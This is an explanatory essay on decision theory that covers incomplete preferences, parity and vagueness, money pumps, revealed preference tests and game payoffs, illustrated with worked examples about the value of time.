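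A rough range for the value of time is sometimes enough to judge a programme. Agness and colleagues don't choose between the farmers' answers, but conclude that an hour is worth between 40% and 100% of the market wage, and apply this range to earlier studies of development programmes. One programme that paid people to stay sober raised their profits by 2.6% if their time was worth nothing and by 2.0% if it was worth the full wage, so the exact rate hardly matters there. But a programme of loans to farmers before the harvest was profitable if their time was worth 60% of the wage, and made a loss at 100%.

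As a norm, the theory is not refuted by people who break it. It implies that the farmer in Turumba A should change at least one of the three answers, but it doesn't determine which. In the table, every row except the first is consistent:

| | Pay wanted per hour | Most cash for a ticket | Most hours for a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer's answers | 80 shillings | 100 shillings | 4 |
| Ask for less pay | 25 shillings | 100 shillings | 4 |
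| Offer more cash | 80 shillings | 320 shillings | 4 |
| Offer fewer hours | 80 shillings | 100 shillings | 1¼ |
| Correct both cash answers | about 51 shillings | about 203 shillings | 4 |

If the farmer has a true rate that only cash distorts, the last row is right and the other repairs are mistakes. But if the farmer constructed each answer when asked, the answers give no reason to prefer one repair over another. The farmer would then have to decide what an hour is worth before using the theory to work out which trades to accept.

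## What if there is no definite exchange rate between two goals?

The farmer in Turumba A could also leave the value of an hour undecided. The farmer's preferences would then be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the farmer would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. This is the strictest sense of "vague", because there would be no exchange rate for questions to reveal.

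A piano teacher might value a free hour at somewhere between $20 and $50. She would accept $60 to teach an extra one-hour lesson and refuse $10. At $30 she would prefer neither the money nor the hour, and the same would be true at $31. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes people like her as having no settled trade-off rate.

### Why the options are not simply level

$30 and the hour can't be equally good to Nora. She prefers $31 to $30, so if they were equally good, she would also prefer $31 to the hour, and she doesn't. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). In general, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B can't be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to 1958, when R. Duncan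 Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Some critics reply that Nora has an exact rate but doesn't know it. If that rate were $34, she would really prefer the hour at both $30 and $31. Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea. The taster judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. She has all the relevant facts and is the authority on how the drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. Chang's answer is weaker for a choice between careers, where a person could easily be wrong about which is better. Nora's case is closer to the drinks, though people can also misjudge what they want.

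Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose that adding one dollar to a sum of money can never change it from being worse than an hour to being better. As we raise the sum from $10 to $60, we must pass some sum that is neither better nor worse than the hour. That sum can't be equal in value to the hour either, because then fifty cents less would be worse than the hour and fifty cents more would be better, and a difference of one dollar would have changed worse to better.

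Some economists hold that preferences are just dispositions to choose. On that view, Nora's preferences can't have gaps, because she has to give the pupil some answer. But she might accept $30 this week and refuse $31 the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an observer, since she may reverse her choice when the same pair comes up again.

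The lack of a definite exchange rate might explain some of the Kenyan farmers' conflicting answers. If an hour was worth anything from 25 to 80 shillings to the farmer in Turumba A, both values implied by the farmer's answers were within that range. But the range is consistent with either answer, so it can't explain why the direct value was usually higher.

### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent Nora's preferences exactly, because any function must rank $30 above the hour, below it or equal to it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory like von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents like her. He thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as a norm.

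In Aumann's theory, a utility function has to agree with the preferences an agent has, but it may also rank pairs that the agent leaves unranked. A function that values Nora's hour at $35 agrees with her preferences, but it also ranks the hour above $30, which she doesn't, so we couldn't use it to find the gaps in her preferences. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that some of the original theorems need an extra condition, such as a stricter form of continuity.

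Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) show in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that if an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, a set of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions can represent them. The agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two functions in the set order the gambles in opposite ways, the agent has no ranking between them.

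For sums this small, we can treat Nora's utility for money as a straight line. Each of her functions then has the form

U = m + r·h

where m is dollars, h is free hours and r is a rate between $20 and $50. Three of them give these scores:

| Option | r = 20 | r = 35 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| An hour plus $5 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| An hour | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| $31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
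| $30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every function ranks $60 above the hour and the hour above $10, so Nora has definite preferences about both offers. The functions differ on whether $30 and $31 are better than the hour, but all rank $31 above $30.

The set also ranks many gambles. If the pupil offers to toss a coin and pay her either $90 or $20 for the lesson, the average is $55, which is more than an hour is worth at any rate in her range, so she should accept. If the toss is for $30 or nothing, she should refuse, because the average of $15 is too low at every rate in the range.

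We could represent the same preferences with only the two functions at the ends of the range. For example, the function with r = 30 is two-thirds of the function with r = 20 plus one-third of the function with r = 50, so it ranks one option above another whenever both of those functions do. Different sets of functions can therefore represent the same agent's preferences. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set is otherwise unique.

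### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what is true when an option falls in the gap, and they offer three accounts. They mostly discuss which option is better, not which one an agent prefers, but the same accounts can be applied to Nora's preferences.

Joseph Raz holds that the two are incomparable, meaning it is false that $30 is better than the hour, worse than it, or equally good. He gives the example that many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare money with a spouse's companionship is part of what it takes to have that companionship. Someone who would compare them may live well in other ways but is not capable of that kind of relationship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be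 acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Chang's own proposal is parity, a fourth way two options can compare besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. Chang considers a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so they are comparable. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither of them is more creative and they aren't equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

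This resembles an old puzzle about baldness. If losing one hair can never make someone bald, a person could lose every hair without becoming bald. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that her argument depends on vague words. Those who think the gap is vagueness take the resemblance as a sign that "better than", like "bald", has borderline cases. On their view, $30 is a borderline case, so it is neither true nor false that $30 is better than the hour.

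A set of utility functions fits all three accounts. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, which would make each function in Nora's set a permissible way to rank her options. On supervaluation, a common theory of vagueness, each function is one acceptable way of making "better" precise, and a statement is true if it holds for all of them. For every rate in her range, $30 is either better than, worse than or exactly equal to the hour, so it is true that one of these relations holds, although there is no fact about which. Raz would deny that any of them holds.

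### The collapsing principle

The best-known argument for vagueness comes from Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*. Suppose Raz is right, and for sums from about $25 to about $45 it is simply false that either the money or the hour is better. We would expect the edges of this zone to be blurred, since it is hard to believe that $45.00 falls inside it and $45.01 doesn't. So at some sum near the upper edge, say $46, it should be neither true nor false that the money is better. At $46 it is also plainly false that the hour is better. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle:

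If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

By this principle, $46 is better than the hour, so it is not a borderline case. The same reasoning applies to every sum near either edge of the zone, so the edges must be sharp. Broome finds this unbelievable, because nobody could detect where the edges were. He concludes that there is no such zone and that the whole gap is vagueness.

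To support the principle, Broome imagines having to name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, the suburb should clearly be named after Exe, with no need to toss a coin. Broome thinks this could be so clear only if Exe were the greater.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is better than Ireland, which is true only if France is large. By the same reasoning, it implies that China is better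 than France, which is true only if France is not large.

Broome accepts this counterexample in a later paper, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, though he thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle leads to contradictions but finds it implausible anyway. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) weaken the principle to escape the counterexamples. In their version, x must be better than y or equally good. This would still rule out Raz's zone, but Broome sees no reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed.

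The vagueness account doesn't depend on the principle. Elson himself defends the account in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these cases. Broome later argues that comparisons in the gap come in degrees. For example, $45 seems closer than $25 to being better than the hour. Vagueness easily explains this, because $45 is better than the hour at every rate from $20 up to $45, while $25 is better only at rates below $25. If it is simply false that either sum is better than the hour, the two sums have the same status. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because a defender of incomparability could find another way to grade the sums.

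Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but declaring one of two careers better would leave open whether it is. This is a good objection when the question is what would be better for someone, but it has less force against vague preferences. If Nora adopts a rate of $35 and sticks to it, then it is settled that she prefers the hour to $30.

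### When no amount of money is enough

An exchange rate can also be missing when an agent ranks every pair of options. An agent with lexicographic preferences compares options on its most important goal first and considers the next goal only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. If free time comes before money, the agent prefers any option with more free time, so no amount of money would compensate it for losing a minute. James Griffin calls this "trumping".

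These preferences are complete and never form a cycle, but they violate continuity. If money and time can take any value, even an ordinal utility function is impossible. For each amount of free time, the function would have to give a higher score to having that time and $1 than to having that time and no money. The intervals between these pairs of scores can't overlap, because more time always comes first. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as amounts of time. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than fractions.

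We can still represent the agent with an ordered pair of utilities, one for time and one for money, and compare the money utilities only when the time utilities are equal. Benavoli and colleagues use such lexicographic utilities where one instruction must take priority over every other task. If Nora's utilities worked this way, money would hardly ever affect her choices, because almost anything she does might slightly change how much free time she can expect.

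A less extreme agent might refuse to sell its last four hours of sleep at any price but sell other hours at ordinary rates. Griffin calls a limit like this a "discontinuity". The agent's preferences violate continuity only when those four hours are at stake.

### Can a trader exploit the gap?

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose Nora starts with a free hour and $5, and a trader offers her $30 for both. At rates from $20 to $50 an hour, what she has is worth between $25 and $55, so she has no preference and may accept. The trader then offers her a free hour for the $30. Again she has no preference and may accept, which leaves her with the hour but without the $5.

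Unlike an agent with circular preferences, Nora doesn't prefer either swap, so she can refuse one without going against any preference. She could, for example, refuse any swap between unranked options that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up. After giving up an hour plus $5 for $30, she would keep the $30 rather than swap it for an hour alone.

The rule must apply only to unranked options. Suppose, in a case adapted from Broome, that Nora foolishly refuses $65 for an hour and the pupil then offers $60. The new offer is worse than the one she refused, but she still prefers it to keeping the hour, so she should accept.

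Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen. Suppose Nora and a friend have the same preferences and $30 each, and someone offers each of them an hour of free time for the $30. Nora got her $30 by giving up an hour plus $5, while her friend found hers in the street. Nora's rule forbids her to make the swap but allows her friend to. On Gustafsson's principle, both should be free to make it, but if Nora does, she suffers a sure loss of $5. Gustafsson blames her incomplete preferences for this.

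His critics can reply that the past matters here because the future doesn't settle the choice. Nora loses nothing by her own standards when she follows the rule, since she never has to take an option she likes less than another available one. The principle is attractive for agents who rank every option, but the dispute is about whether it also binds agents with gaps in their rankings. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley likewise argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over a sequence of decisions. The paper's example is someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari.

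Nora also has to look ahead. Suppose she starts with a plain hour, and the trader offers $30 for it and will then offer an hour plus $5 for the $30. If she refuses the first swap, she misses out on an extra $5. *Why Not Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as two parties who can each veto a trade. Here, one party values an hour at $20 and the other at $50. If they consider only the next trade, the party with the higher rate vetoes the $30 offer, and they lose the chance to gain $5. A comment on the post proposes a "Caprice Rule" that avoids this loss, provided the agent foresees the later offer. Nora would then make the first swap, after which she could either keep the $30 or trade it for the hour plus $5.

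If her gap is vagueness, Broome explains what goes wrong in the original pump differently. Swapping an hour plus $5 for $30 is a mistake if an hour is worth more than $25. Swapping $30 for an hour is a mistake if an hour is worth less than $30. Every rate makes at least one of the swaps a mistake, so she definitely chose wrongly, even though there may be no fact about which swap was wrong. Chang counts this against the vagueness account, because she thinks hard choices don't restrict people in this way. She holds that people can avoid these losses by committing themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to stay with it. But Broome points out that people often choose without committing themselves.

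### Choosing under uncertainty

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a problem that involves only one choice. Suppose someone has tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes holds a voucher for a free hour and which holds $30. Nora doesn't know how the coin landed. She can take either box, and if she takes the left one, she also gets $1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | An hour plus $1 | $31 |
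| Right box | $30 | An hour |

It seems obvious that she should take the left box. Each box gives her an even chance of the hour or the $30, and the left one comes with an extra dollar. But if she knew that the coin had landed heads, she would have no preference between the boxes, and the same is true of tails. She knows this already, so it may seem odd that she must have a preference now.

The set of utility functions supports taking the dollar. At any rate r, the left box has an expected utility of ½(r + 1) + ½ × 31 = ½r + 16, and the right box has ½ × 30 + ½r = ½r + 15, so the left box is always better by one dollar. At a rate of $40, for instance, it is $11 better on heads and $9 worse on tails. To justify taking the right box, Nora would have to value an hour at less than $29 when she thinks about heads and more than $31 when she thinks about tails, and no single rate can be both.

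Anyone who accepts independence for agents with incomplete preferences has to conclude that the chooser should take the left box, which has the added dollar. Without the dollar, the two boxes would offer the same gamble, and adding it improves both of the left box's possible prizes. Some philosophers still think either box is permissible, because they give priority to what the chooser would prefer if she knew all the facts. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a further puzzle in which several plausible conditions on choice can't all be true, so a theory for agents with incomplete preferences has to give up at least one of them.

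### What an agent with gaps may choose

Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising from maximising, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent optimises by choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, and maximises by choosing one that isn't worse than any alternative. The two are the same for an agent with complete preferences. When Nora chooses between $30 and the hour, she can't optimise, because neither is at least as good as the other, but she maximises whichever she takes.

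Chang objects that a choice between truly incomparable options can't be justified, because a justified choice needs some positive comparison between them. Raz thinks Nora's choice is justified because she has good reasons for each option and no reason defeats either.

With three or more options, Sen's rule can be too lenient. Suppose Nora can also choose half an hour plus $14. This is better than a full hour at rates below $28, and better than $30 at rates above $32. Sen's rule lets her choose it because neither alternative is better at every rate, but it isn't the best of the three at any rate. A stricter rule would permit only options that are best according to at least one function in her set, which leaves the hour and the $30.

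A coin toss supports the stricter rule. If Nora tosses a coin to choose between the hour and the $30, her expected utility is ½r + 15, while the compromise of half an hour plus $14 is worth ½r + 14. The toss is worth a dollar more at every exchange rate, so even Sen's rule forbids the compromise if she can toss a coin.

Both rules give a definite list of permissible choices for any set of utility functions, so maximisation remains well defined even when it doesn't single out one option. It offers less guidance when the range of exchange rates is wider. If Nora valued an hour at between $34 and $36, few of the offers she received would fall within that range. If her range were $1 to $1,000, she could either accept or refuse almost any offer a pupil was likely to make.

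## If any behaviour can be called utility maximising, does the theory say anything?

If Nora's range of exchange rates is wide enough, almost anything she does counts as maximising. Some critics think the same is true of every agent, even one with exact exchange rates, because a theorist can always find some utility function that fits what the agent did. If they are right, the theory is empty, since no behaviour could conflict with it.

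*On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson, 2012) separates two claims that economists often confuse. The first is that people maximise rewards an observer can count, usually money. Hodgson thinks experiments have refuted this. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but players often reject small ones.

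Hodgson argues that no evidence could refute the other claim, that people maximise utility, because nobody can observe utility. If someone takes $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, a theorist can suppose that she dislikes long shots. If a diner prefers steak to fish one day and fish to steak the next, the theorist can suppose that he has seen a television report about mad cow disease. Even if someone's preferences are circular, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the theorist can reply that the two Cs were slightly different because she met them at different times. Hodgson expresses this as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about the situation. Since E is never the same twice, the theory never requires two choices to be consistent.

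Hodgson thinks the theory could be false, because people might not be maximising anything, so he doesn't call it a tautology. But he thinks we could never find out if it were false. He also objects that a theory that fits everything explains very little. For example, saying that a chicken crossed the road "to maximize its utility" gives no information about chickens or roads.

### The trivial utility function

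Hodgson's examples all rely on a believable motive, such as fear of infected beef, but a theorist doesn't need one. We can take any agent, write down the complete history of what it does, and give that history a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. Suppose Dana pays three dollars over a series of swaps and ends up with the package she started with. That history has a utility of 1, so by this function she could not have done better.

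An early version of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contains a more general construction. Dewey was discussing "O-maximisers", artificial agents that act to bring about the histories to which they assign the most utility. For any agent, given what it would do in every situation it could meet, we can assign a history a utility of 1 if every act in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Dewey concluded that we can describe any agent as an O-maximiser.

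Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a very capable system will avoid choices that conflict with one another, so it will maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals in the world. Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow. A robot that only twitches maximises a trivial utility function, but it isn't pursuing anything. To show that a system will have goals, we need a further reason, such as that people will train it to achieve particular results. Grace (2021) answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the need for coherence still pushes systems towards having goals.

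The simplest trivial function has implications if we aren't allowed to change it afterwards. Suppose Dana takes the leave package, and we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which she does so and 0 to every other history. The function then implies that she is indifferent between the cash package and nothing. If we offer her that choice, she will take the cash, and the function will be wrong. Dewey's version can't fail in this way, because it already includes what she would choose. But we would have to know all her choices before we could write it down, so it could never predict one.

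### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The theory has more content if we decide what counts as an outcome before we see the choices. Suppose Leo, a courier, has 50 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and we assume that he cares only about money and free time and wants more of both. His wage and his other income change from one week to the next:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $10 |
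| Other income | None | $300 |
| Leo's choice | $200 and 40 free hours | $650 and 15 free hours |
| Cost of his choice | $1,000 | $800 |
| Cost of the other week's choice | $950 | $600 |

As in Becker's model, each free hour costs the hourly wage, so Leo's choice in week 1 costs $800 for the free time plus the $200 he kept to spend.

In week 1, Leo chose $200 and 40 free hours when he could have had $700 and 15 free hours, which is better than the package he took in week 2. So he must prefer the week 1 package to the week 2 package. But in week 2 he turned down $400 and 40 free hours, which is better than the week 1 package, so he must also prefer the week 2 package to the week 1 package. No utility function that rises with both money and free time can fit these two choices.

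We need to assume that Leo wants more of both. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, 2024) point out that without some restriction of this kind, a constant utility function fits any choices, because someone who is indifferent between all packages could choose any of them.

Economists infer preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. If someone chooses package A when B costs no more, we infer that they like A at least as much as B. If B costs less, we infer that they strictly prefer A. A set of choices passes a test called the generalised axiom of revealed preference if no chain of these comparisons leads from a package back to itself with a strict preference along the way.

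Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good will pass the test. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of choices passes, some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits all of them. The test therefore covers everything that utility maximisation implies about such choices. Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that no further test of the same data could show that someone who passes is irrational.

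The proof also gives a way to build the function. Suppose that in week 2 Leo had instead chosen $400 and 40 free hours. He couldn't have afforded this in week 1, so his choices no longer conflict. If c is money and L is free hours, Afriat's method can produce the function

U = the smaller of c + 20L and c + 10L + 400

This function values each of Leo's first 40 free hours at $20 and any further hours at $10. No package he could afford in either week scores higher than the one he chose. But a function that values each of the first 40 hours at $30 and the rest at $5 fits his choices equally well. If he earned $25 an hour and had no other income, he would take no free time under the first function and 40 free hours under the second. Two choices are too few to determine his utility function, but seeing what he does at other wages would narrow it down.

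### Measuring inconsistency

A single conflict is enough to fail Afriat's test, however small it is, so economists have developed scores for how serious the conflicts are. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe four of them. The last column applies them to Leo's original choices:

| Score | What it measures | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | How far we must shrink the budgets to remove every conflict, where 1 means there is none | 0.95 |
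| Houtman-Maks index | The largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another | 50% |
| Money pump index | What a trader could gain from the conflict, as a share of total spending | 14% |
| Minimum cost index | The cost of the cheapest comparisons we could ignore to remove every conflict, as a share of total spending | 2.8% |

Leo's efficiency score is 0.95 because the week 2 package would have been only 5% cheaper than the one he chose in week 1. If he really prefers the week 2 package, he wasted $50 out of $1,000 in week 1.

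Chen and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In an experiment, each customer made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The tokens were worth different amounts in each account, and each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. The researchers also had two years of data on the same people's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. In the experiment, 28% of the customers had no conflicts, compared with 15.5% in the supermarket. The average efficiency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket.

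To see how easy the tests were to pass, the researchers simulated people who chose at random. Only 1.5% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 in the experiment, and 6.2% did in the supermarket. This is good evidence that the theory isn't empty, since a theory that fitted any behaviour would have fitted the random choices too.

A more demanding test compared each customer's choices with versions in which their own pattern of spending was shuffled between rounds or months. In the experiment, 77% of customers were more consistent than at least 95% of their shuffled versions, but in the supermarket only 23% of customers were. The high average score in the supermarket is therefore weak evidence that people were maximising anything as they shopped. Some economists treat such scores as a measure of how well people make decisions in general, and have used them to help explain differences in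 wealth. That interpretation is harder to defend because customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

Andrews proposes using similar scores to evaluate and train language models, because a researcher can calculate them without knowing the right answers. A model with perfect scores could still have a terrible objective, as Andrews acknowledges, because consistency doesn't determine what an agent is trying to achieve.

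### Which differences between outcomes count?

Leo's conflict disappears if we let his utility depend on the week. His choice in week 1 maximises ln c + 4 ln L, and his choice in week 2 maximises ln c + 0.23 ln L. Both are Omar's function with a different weight on free time. By this account, free time mattered about 17 times as much to Leo in week 1 as in week 2. That could be true if his sister was visiting in week 1, or if his rent was due in week 2. But we could find such a pair of weights for almost any two choices, so the weights alone are not evidence that anything changed.

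Some theorists defend the people in Allais's example in a similar way, by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as a separate outcome. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines Broome's objection to this strategy. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. "Home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" are therefore different outcomes to him. He ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering, so his preferences aren't circular. But if any difference can separate two outcomes, we can explain away every circular preference in this way, and transitivity rules nothing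 out.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Leo can't defend himself by saying that one choice was in week 1 and the other in week 2, but he can say that his rent was due. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require agents to be indifferent when the distinction gives them no good reason for a preference. Both rules require someone to judge which preferences are rational in themselves. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that any preferences are acceptable if they are consistent. Broome argues that they can't hold this view, because without such judgements a requirement of consistency doesn't rule out any preferences.

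James Dreier tried to avoid this conclusion by asking only what Maurice cares about. Maurice could imagine comparing mountaineering with "home, having turned down Rome", even though he could never actually face that choice. If he prefers home in this comparison, what he turned down matters to him. Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. Rome makes her homesick, but only when she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, we need to distinguish between two ways of being in Rome, and Dreier's question about home would miss that distinction. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory of how to find one.

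Amartya Sen describes a host who offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes a small apple over a big one. Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent just by looking at them, because consistency depends on what the person is trying to do.

We can often check this independently. If the guest is being polite, he should take the big apple when nobody else wants it. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should be more willing to stay at home when nobody will know that he could have gone mountaineering. If he still chooses the mountains, his explanation is probably wrong. A theorist could then suggest another motive, as Hodgson says, but that motive would need its own evidence. Hodgson admits that his argument resembles a general problem in science,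 since we can never test a hypothesis without other assumptions. Scientists still abandon a theory when they have to keep inventing new assumptions to save it.

We could also avoid trivial functions by defining outcomes narrowly, for example as the money and free time an agent has at the end of the week. Paying to go round in a circle would then be irrational. But this definition would also leave out things people care about for good reasons, such as keeping a promise to babysit.

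### Are simpler functions better?

Another option is to allow detailed outcomes but prefer simple utility functions. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people made 22 choices about how to divide their spending between ham and tomatoes. A trivial function would need a separate entry for each choice, so it would be no shorter than the list of choices. The researchers fitted a function with only two adjustable numbers, the relative weight of the two foods and the curvature. If a function like this fits the 22 choices well, it captures a pattern in them and can be used to predict a 23rd.

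A simple utility function is useful only if it also rules out most of what the agent could have done. The constant function is the simplest of all, but it fits any behaviour. How simple a function looks depends on the language we use to describe it. "Take the best fruit that is polite" is short in English, but it would be much longer if we had to define politeness by listing every combination of fruit. Some people also have complicated preferences, and a simple function would describe them wrongly.

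### The cost of adding goals

Decision theorists answer the original complaint about interacting goals by putting everything the agent cares about into the outcome. But each goal we add gives the theory another way to explain a choice, so it rules out less behaviour.

Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, shows that if we leave out just one of the goods a consumer is choosing between, the revealed preference test places essentially no restrictions on the choices we do see. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a mistake in Varian's proof and supplied a new proof.

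Suppose that in week 2, unknown to us, a cousin also gave Leo a concert ticket, which would have cost him $60 in week 1. With the ticket, the week 2 package would have cost him $950 + $60 = $1,010 in week 1, more than the $1,000 he had. We can then no longer infer from his week 1 choice that he preferred that week's package, so the conflict disappears. If the ticket would have cost only $40, he could have afforded everything for $990, and the conflict would remain. So we need to know both whether he had a ticket and what it would have cost. Varian proved that knowing only the quantity of the missing good, or only its price, leaves the choices essentially unrestricted.

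Researchers usually deal with missing goods by assuming separability, meaning that people's ranking of the goods in the study doesn't depend on anything else. Chen and colleagues assume this about meat and vegetables. But the complaint is about goals that affect one another, and for those the assumption may well be false. If Dana's ranking of packages of money and free time depends on whether her friends are free to travel, a test that leaves them out could show a conflict where there is none. Including companionship in the outcome would correct this, but companionship has no market price, so the test would be much less able to detect real conflicts.

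An observer who knows that an agent maximises utility, but not what it cares about, can therefore predict very little. Dana and Ines, the laboratory technician, are in a better position when they make their own decisions, because they usually know what matters to them. If Ines gives the analyst conflicting answers about what her leave is worth, she could claim that her circumstances changed between the questions. But if nothing she cares about has changed, she has contradicted herself, and she can tell even if the analyst can't.

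## What do the payoffs in a game stand for when players care about money and time?

Ines could choose a contract using only her own preferences. In a game, one player's best choice can depend on what the others do, so their preferences matter too. Game theorists describe a game by listing the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so they must reflect everything a player cares about in the result. Because a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit, we could double all of one player's payoffs without changing the game.

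A table of dollars and hours therefore becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences. The economist Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the table without preferences a "game protocol".

### One protocol, four games

Rosa and Karim share the profits of a market stall. On Friday evening, each decides separately whether to spend two hours baking for the next day.

| | Karim works | Karim skips |
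|---|---|---|
| Rosa works | $100 each, and both work 2 hours | $60 each, and Rosa works 2 hours |
| Rosa skips | $60 each, and Karim works 2 hours | No money and no work |

Suppose an hour is worth v dollars to both of them, and each one's utility is money minus v times hours worked. If Karim works, Rosa gets 100 − 2v by working and 60 by skipping, so she should work if v is below $20. If Karim skips, she gets 60 − 2v by working and 0 by skipping, so she should work if v is below $30. The same is true of Karim. Here are Rosa's payoffs at four values of v:

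| Value of an hour | Both work | Only Rosa works | Only Karim works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| $25 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| $40 | 20 | −20 | 60 | 0 |
| $60 | −20 | −60 | 60 | 0 |

Below $20, working is always best, so both work.

From $20 to $30, each wants to work only if the other skips. The game then has two stable results, one in which only Rosa works and one in which only Karim does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, and at $25 each works with a probability of one half.

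From $30 to $50, the partners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both worked. Above $50, skipping is still always best, and both do better if both skip than if both work.

The complaint about vagueness is most persuasive here. The money and hours are the same in every row, but we can't say which game Rosa and Karim are playing until we know what an hour is worth. A contract obliging both to work would make them better off if an hour is worth $40, but worse off if it is worth $60.

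We don't need an exact figure, though. If each partner values an hour at somewhere between $32 and $45, both will skip, even if their rates differ, and each would prefer that both worked. A range of $28 to $32 is narrower but less useful, because it includes the threshold at $30. The threshold at $50 doesn't affect what they will do, only whether they have reason to regret it. Away from the thresholds, the exact rate matters only if the partners choose at random. In that equilibrium, each works with probability 3 − v/10, which falls from 0.8 at $22 to 0.2 at $28.

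### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Rosa may know what an hour is worth to her but not what it is worth to Karim. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. It can arise even when only money is at stake. Harsanyi (1967) observes in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* that players may know that everyone wants more money without knowing how much risk each would take to get it.

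Such games seem to lead to an infinite regress. Rosa's choice depends on what she thinks an hour is worth to Karim. It may also depend on what she thinks he believes an hour is worth to her, on what she thinks he believes about her beliefs, and so on.

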